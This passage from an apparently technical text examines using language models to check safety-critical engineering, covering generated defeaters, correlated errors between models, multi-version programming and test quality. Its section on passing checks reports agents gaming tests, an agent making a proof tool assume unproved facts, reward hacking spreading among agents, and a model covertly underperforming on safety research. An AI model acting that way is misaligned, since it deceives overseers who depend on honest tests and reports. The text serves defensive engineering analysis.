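Viger argues that generating defeaters is a safe use of a model because a made-up defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. At worst, the team becomes overcautious. This is true of any single defeater, but a team has limited time, and investigating false doubts leaves less of it for real ones.

Suppose a safety case has 500 claims, a model lists five doubts about each, and an engineer needs ten minutes to assess each doubt. Assessing them all would take about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. If she accepts 32% of the doubts, as Viger's practitioners did, she will have spent about 283 of those hours on the 1,700 she rejects. Each of the 800 she accepts then needs evidence to answer it, or stays in the argument as a remaining risk. By then she will also be used to rejecting two doubts out of three, so she may reject an important one.

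A long list of defeaters can also create false confidence, because an argument that answers 800 doubts looks thoroughly tested even if the most important one is missing. When Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters, they found the general class of the one he considered key, but not the defeater itself. He lists "swamping" among the drawbacks, along with the problem that almost anything might be a defeater.

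In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) tried to build an automatic filter for LLM-generated defeaters from Viger's data. Two experts had rated how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why, from 0 (missing) to 2 (specific and reasonable). The experts often disagreed. For the "why" part of the defeaters about an adaptive cruise control, they gave the same rating 56% of the time, compared with the 57% expected by chance.

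The researchers trained small classifiers on the defeaters that the experts agreed about and tested them on the rest. They report an average F1 of 0.84, but they appear to have counted a rating as right if it matched either expert's. Against each expert separately, the same classifier's F1 was only 0.43 to 0.69. It gave the top rating in 92% of cases, compared with 55% and 68% for the experts. A filter that approves almost everything won't save the engineer much reading, and a better one seems hard to train until experts agree on what a good defeater is.

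### Finding what a design change affects

Viger's group also uses models to find the parts of an argument that a design change affects. An engineer gives the model the argument and describes the change. The model lists the affected elements with a reason for each, and the engineer revises them by hand. For example, if the brake's threshold changes from one second to 0.8, the traceability links lead to the requirement and its tests, but they may not lead to a claim elsewhere that drivers have time to react to the warning. That claim also depends on the threshold, and a model that reads the whole argument could find it without a link.

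Viger reports only preliminary results. The models did well on very constrained changes, such as replacing one argument pattern with another everywhere. Evaluation of a wider range of changes was still under way in May 2025. As in hazard analysis, omissions are the main danger, because an engineer probably won't look at an affected element that isn't on the list.

### When two checkers miss the same fault

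If a model misses one fault in ten, it is tempting to add a second model with the same record and expect the pair to miss one in a hundred. That is right only if their misses are independent. Let *p* be the share of faults that each checker misses, and *c* the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that knowing what one missed tells you nothing about the other, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same faults. By the definition of correlation,

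*c* = (share missed by both − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

and therefore

share missed by both = *p*² + *c* · *p*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Even at a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches almost half of what the first one misses, so it's worth having. But the team would be wrong to claim a joint miss rate of 1% in its safety case. The relative error from assuming independence also grows as the checkers improve. At a correlation of 0.25, the assumption understates the joint miss rate about threefold for checkers that each miss 10%, and about 26-fold for checkers that each miss 1%.

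If the checkers have different miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes *p*₁*p*₂ + *c*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). In an earlier example, a person who finds 80% of the hazards and an AI system that finds 60% together miss 8%. With a correlation of 0.25, they would miss 13%.

### How often models err together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge the same statements as true or false, and measured how often pairs of models both accepted a false one. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.25. It could be higher when one model checks text that another has written, which the researchers didn't test.

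Pairing models from different families helped only a little. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

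In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is evidence against expecting better models to be better checks on each other.

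*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a comparison of nine judging models with 39 others, in which every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. A company therefore can't avoid favouritism just by barring a model from marking its own work.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to find some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. After removing the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors this way. In the rest, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which the method can't distinguish from correct answers.

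### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers had the same problem with human programmers. One way to protect against software faults is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and use the majority output. Testing with separately written versions also takes little effort, because a computer can compare two versions on any number of inputs and flag every difference. Both uses depend on the versions failing independently.

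*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Twenty-three of the versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent, and on two of those tests eight versions failed.

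The students had made similar mistakes in the hard parts without copying from each other. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. About half of the faults affected at least two programs, and every shared fault that the researchers had examined so far appeared in programs from both universities.

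In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million runs. The other 21 again failed together more often than expected, on 429 tests instead of the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many had made the same geometrical mistake. They needed the smallest circle that contains three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points are almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

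Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the first average. Voting is good at removing such outliers, but it can't remove a mistake that two of the three versions share. The worst groups each failed 419 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, that figure fell to 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases (such as the largest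 allowed input), where a second opinion on safety-critical code would be most useful.

### Estimating the doubts that nobody listed

The overlap between two lists can also suggest how much both have missed. Bloomfield borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it has tags. If the first catch has *n*₁ fish, the second has *n*₂, and *m* of those have tags, the lake holds roughly

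*N* = *n*₁ · *n*₂ / *m*

The calculation for planted errors uses the same reasoning. Bloomfield treated ChatGPT's defeaters as the first catch and Gemini's as the second. He estimated a total of about 70 defeaters for the overall list of 40, and about 30 for a list of the top 20, which he called the "fat fish". He called the results "not meaningful", but offered them as a hint of how the approach might work.

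The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a defeater more likely to be on the other. Two models trained on much of the same text will break this assumption, because both will list the defeaters that textbooks mention often. That makes *m* too large and the estimate too low.

The formula for joint misses shows how large the error can be. Suppose an argument has 100 real defeaters and each model finds 20. If the models were independent, they would share four, and the estimate would be 20 × 20 / 4 = 100, which is correct. With a correlation of 0.25, they would share eight, and the estimate would drop to 50. The team would have found 32 different defeaters and would believe that 18 were missing, when 68 were.

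Useless doubts push the estimate the other way, since they lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap. The team should remove them first and decide when two entries count as the same. In Bloomfield's lists, ChatGPT raised a general doubt about oversimplified models and Gemini gave a specific example of it. Counting such pairs as matches can change the result a lot. After that, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum. A high number is a good reason to keep looking for doubts, but the team shouldn't stop just because the number is low.

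### Tests that copy the code's mistakes

Models write tests as readily as they write code, and a test is only as good as its expected result. Suppose the brake's programmer, human or not, puts a decimal point in the wrong place:

`if (timeToCollision < 0.1F) { demandFullBraking(); }`

A model that is given this function and asked for unit tests will probably work out what the code does and treat that as correct. One test might expect full braking at 0.05 seconds and another no braking at 0.5 seconds. Both tests pass, and together they run every line. But the requirement calls for full braking at 0.5 seconds, so the second test passes only while the fault remains. If an engineer later corrects the threshold, that test will fail and she may think she has broken something.

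Such tests can show whether a later edit has changed the program's behaviour, but they aren't evidence that the behaviour is right. To provide that evidence, the model writing the tests should get the requirement and the function's name and inputs, but not its code. Tests written this way would expose the misplaced decimal point. They might not expose a misreading of the requirement, which the same model may repeat in its tests.

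### Passing the check without doing the job

Suppose the team has a correct test that expects full braking at 0.5 seconds and tells an agent to make it pass. The agent can correct the threshold, but it can also add a line that brakes when the time is exactly 0.5 seconds, change the expected result, or mark the test as one to skip. The test report looks fine in every case. Philipp's agent did something similar when it made the proof tool assume the facts that it couldn't prove. Training that rewards passing tests can encourage such workarounds, because the agent gets the same reward however it makes the tests pass.

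A team can stop agents from editing the tests and keep some tests hidden. It could also have a second agent look for cheating, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that agents pick up cheating from one another, so the second agent may start cheating too. The correlation between two agents' behavior can therefore rise while they work if they see each other's output, rather than being fixed by their training.

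A checker may also put in less effort without saying so. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models did this on some AI safety research. There is no particular reason to expect the same when a model checks work on a brake system, but a model's miss rate may depend on the kind of task, so a team should measure it on the work it wants checked.

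Some judgements are hard even for a model that tries. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that models were worse than people at picking the better of two AI safety research proposals. Deciding whether the evidence for a claim in a safety case is good enough is a similar kind of judgement, with no test to settle it. A model's skill at problems with checkable answers, such as proofs, may therefore be a poor guide to how well it judges safety evidence.

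### Which separations help

Using a different model as the second checker helps somewhat, but its accuracy matters more than which company made it. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would cut the share of faults both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Replacing it with a model that misses only 5% would cut that share to 2.9%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36. A second copy of the same model with a new prompt is the weakest choice, judging by Nogueira and colleagues' results.

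**Different inputs** probably help more, if they give the checker new information and not just new wording. A model checking a licensing chapter should have the original design documents, because nothing in the draft shows that 10,500 should be 5,500. A model looking for missing hazards should make its own list before it sees the first one. It also shouldn't see other agents' results or the author's explanation, which could lead it to the same mistake. None of these experiments measured how much these arrangements reduce the correlation between errors in safety work.

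**Tools that aren't AI** have the clearest advantage, because their errors don't come from the model's training text. A compiler, a simulator or a proof checker applies fixed rules regardless of what the model wrote. Philipp found his swapped encryption fields by connecting the program to OpenSSH, which other people had written long before. But these tools check only what someone has stated precisely. They can find an unsupported goal in a safety argument, but they can't judge whether tests on a dry track are good enough evidence.

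A team still needs people for judgements of that kind, despite the limits of human reviewers. Human analysts questioned the 10 MHz signal when GPT-3.5 didn't, and Viger's practitioners found defeaters that the model missed. But people's errors can overlap with a model's, especially in the hard parts of a problem, just as the errors of Knight and Leveson's students overlapped with each other's.

A team can measure how much its own checkers' misses overlap by planting faults in a copy of the work. If it plants 100 faults and two checkers each miss ten, including four that both miss, the correlation between their misses is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.33. This figure is rough because there are only four shared misses, and it applies only to faults like the planted ones, but it's a better basis for a safety case than assuming zero correlation.
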